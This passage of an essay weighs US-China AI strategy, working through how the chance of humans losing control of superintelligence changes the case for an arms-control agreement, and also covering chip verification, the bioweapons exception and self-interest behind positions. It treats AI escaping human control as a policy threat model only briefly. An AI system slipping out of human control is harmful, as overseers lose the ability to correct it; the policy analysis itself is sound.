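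*L* depends heavily on the chance of losing control. Suppose the lead-first path scores 0.875 if humans keep control and 0 if they lose it. A 20 per cent chance of losing control makes *L* 0.7, and a 71 per cent chance makes it 0.25. Someone who gives an agreement a 30 per cent chance would switch strategies when the chance of losing control reached about 53 per cent.

Better verification might not change the first person's choice. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that the two governments would sign an agreement in time, and a 50 per cent chance that they would keep it, which gives a 30 per cent chance overall. Perfect inspections that made both governments keep it would raise the overall chance to 60 per cent, still below the 71 per cent needed. Reaching that level would also require a more willing China or more time.

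Fear of an authoritarian victory also raises the required chance. Someone who thinks that China would cheat, win and rule the world might score a failed attempt at 0 instead of 0.2, which would raise the required chance from 71 to 78 per cent when *L* is 0.7. The effect is fairly small because a failed attempt already scored badly. If a failed attempt would do much less harm, the required chance would fall a lot.

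### What if a failed attempt costs less?

The calculation above doesn't show how much more the first person loses if an attempt fails. That person ends up 0.5 worse off than on the lead-first path, compared with 0.05 for the second person. The next table varies that loss.

| Loss if the attempt fails, compared with the lead-first path | Chance needed if *L* is 0.7 | Chance needed if *L* is 0.25 |
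|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | Not possible on this scale |
| 0.2 | 50% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 7% |

If failure leaves each of them 0.1 worse off on the scale, they should still choose differently at a 30 per cent chance of success, but only narrowly. If it leaves each of them 0.05 worse off, both should attempt an agreement at that chance. The second person should attempt one at 30 per cent even if failure would be the worst outcome on the scale, because the required chance would then be 28 per cent.

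The harm from a failed attempt at an agreement depends on what the United States gives up while trying. If it ended its chip controls and stopped its own labs before inspections began, failure could hurt it badly. If it kept the controls and only published terms for a mutual halt, as in the combined plan described earlier, it would lose little if Beijing refused. Many supporters of a lead could accept such an attempt without changing their estimate of the danger.

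Plan A would also limit the harm from failure. Each country would know where nearly all of the other's chips were and could see what known data centres were doing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls such a deal "trustless" because neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. The AI Futures Project expects about 98.5 per cent of existing chips to be found and, according to Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

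That estimate is very important to the plan and may be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures would leave about 5 per cent of the world's frontier chips unaccounted for, rather than 1.5 per cent. Even 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, although no single country would have them all. A supporter of a lead who doubted the estimate would have good reason to expect more harm from failure.

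Supporters of an agreement also disagree about how long one could last. Alexander worries that a deal would eventually fall apart, as the Iran nuclear deal did, and that waiting too long is also risky. Plan A therefore uses the time to build AI at the level of top human experts, keeps it in guarded data centres and puts it to work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, describe an economy that roughly doubles every year during this slowdown. MIRI would stop well before AI reached that level, because its researchers do not trust current methods to keep such systems safe. Both plans begin with a deal with China, but they differ over how much danger is acceptable.

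### The exception for biological weapons

Amodei is sceptical about cooperation but makes an exception for biological weapons, since even dictatorships fear bioterrorism. He argues that a person who knows how to release a plague today has probably spent years in training and has a career to lose. He worries that AI could remove that protection by guiding an angry amateur through every step for weeks or months. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Ball, who firmly opposes a ban on superintelligence, also calls AI's use in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously".

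Amodei makes this exception even though biological weapons are hard to inspect for, as the secret Soviet programme showed. A model that helps terrorists can also run in many places, and anyone can download some models for free. If his scepticism about China came mainly from the difficulty of verification, he should be at least as sceptical here. He is more hopeful because he thinks every government wants the same result.

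Governments would share an interest in stopping superintelligence too if they all expected to lose control of it. Amodei expects authoritarian countries to keep developing it because he thinks they will see it as an enormous prize, and he thinks whoever develops it first might well keep control of it. So he and MIRI disagree about whether China would comply partly because they disagree about what superintelligence would do.

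But a ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up much more. Amodei says the filters that block dangerous biological answers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A company can add such a filter and keep its best model. Governments could also stop terrorists from using AI for biology without limiting their own armies, whereas MIRI's draft would stop governments' most advanced projects. Shared fear would have to be very strong to justify that sacrifice.

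Even cheap measures can fail when they depend on companies acting alone. Amodei worries that companies may drop their filters to save money if their competitors do. He also cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom DNA filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. None of these companies wants an epidemic, but US federal law doesn't require them to check what they are asked to make. A common interest makes cooperation possible, but governments still have to write the rules.

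Computer security is a less clear case. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes the new dialogue between the US and China as narrowly focused on the kinds of security problems that Mythos exposed, and predicts that it will widen if the two countries can keep it going. Both governments want to stop criminals from attacking banks and hospitals, but each also gains from being able to break into the other's computers. They are therefore more likely to cooperate against criminals than to limit their own hacking.

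### Does self-interest explain the split?

A simpler explanation is that people support whatever benefits them. AI companies profit if governments let them keep building while cutting off their Chinese competitors. Campaign groups attract money and attention by warning of disaster, and would have less to do if the danger turned out to be small.

Critics have made the first accusation. In an Outlook Business report, David Sacks complained that Anthropic warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead anyway, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that the company did not really want a pause and was promoting its coming stock-market listing. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion at the time, so a reputation for building uniquely powerful AI could be worth a great deal to it.

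Amodei makes a similar complaint about some of the people most worried about AI, saying their sensationalism in 2023 and 2024 provoked a backlash. Zvi answers that economic and political interests coordinated the backlash, and that most people giving warnings had been very restrained. Each side is quicker to attribute the other's behaviour to motives than to explain its own that way.

Statements that hurt the speaker's own interests are the best evidence of sincerity, but it is hard to tell how much they hurt. Amodei points out that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in a year while it openly opposed government policy on AI. He means this as proof that a company can speak honestly and still prosper. It also means that speaking out may not have been much of a sacrifice, which makes it weaker evidence of good faith.

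Anthropic's relations with Washington are also mixed. Goldstein notes that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models in the same month that reports described its engineers helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. A company that only wanted government favour would probably have avoided that dispute, but one that sold AI to intelligence agencies would also gain from a policy that treated AI as a weapon against China.

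Self-interest can't explain everyone's position. Alexander and Zvi do not run AI companies, yet both want to keep advanced chips from China. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations working on verification, but that gives him no obvious personal reason to support export controls.

How people act when their interests change would be better evidence. If Anthropic lost interest in a pause after its stock-market listing, or began to want one only after it fell behind its American rivals, the critics' explanation would look much stronger. A campaign group would deserve similar suspicion if its warnings stayed the same after several years of good results in alignment research. Researchers could also compare what people said about the danger before and after they joined a company or a campaign. If their estimates changed soon after they joined, self-interest or the influence of colleagues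 would be a likely cause. If the two groups already disagreed before joining, they probably chose employers who shared their views.
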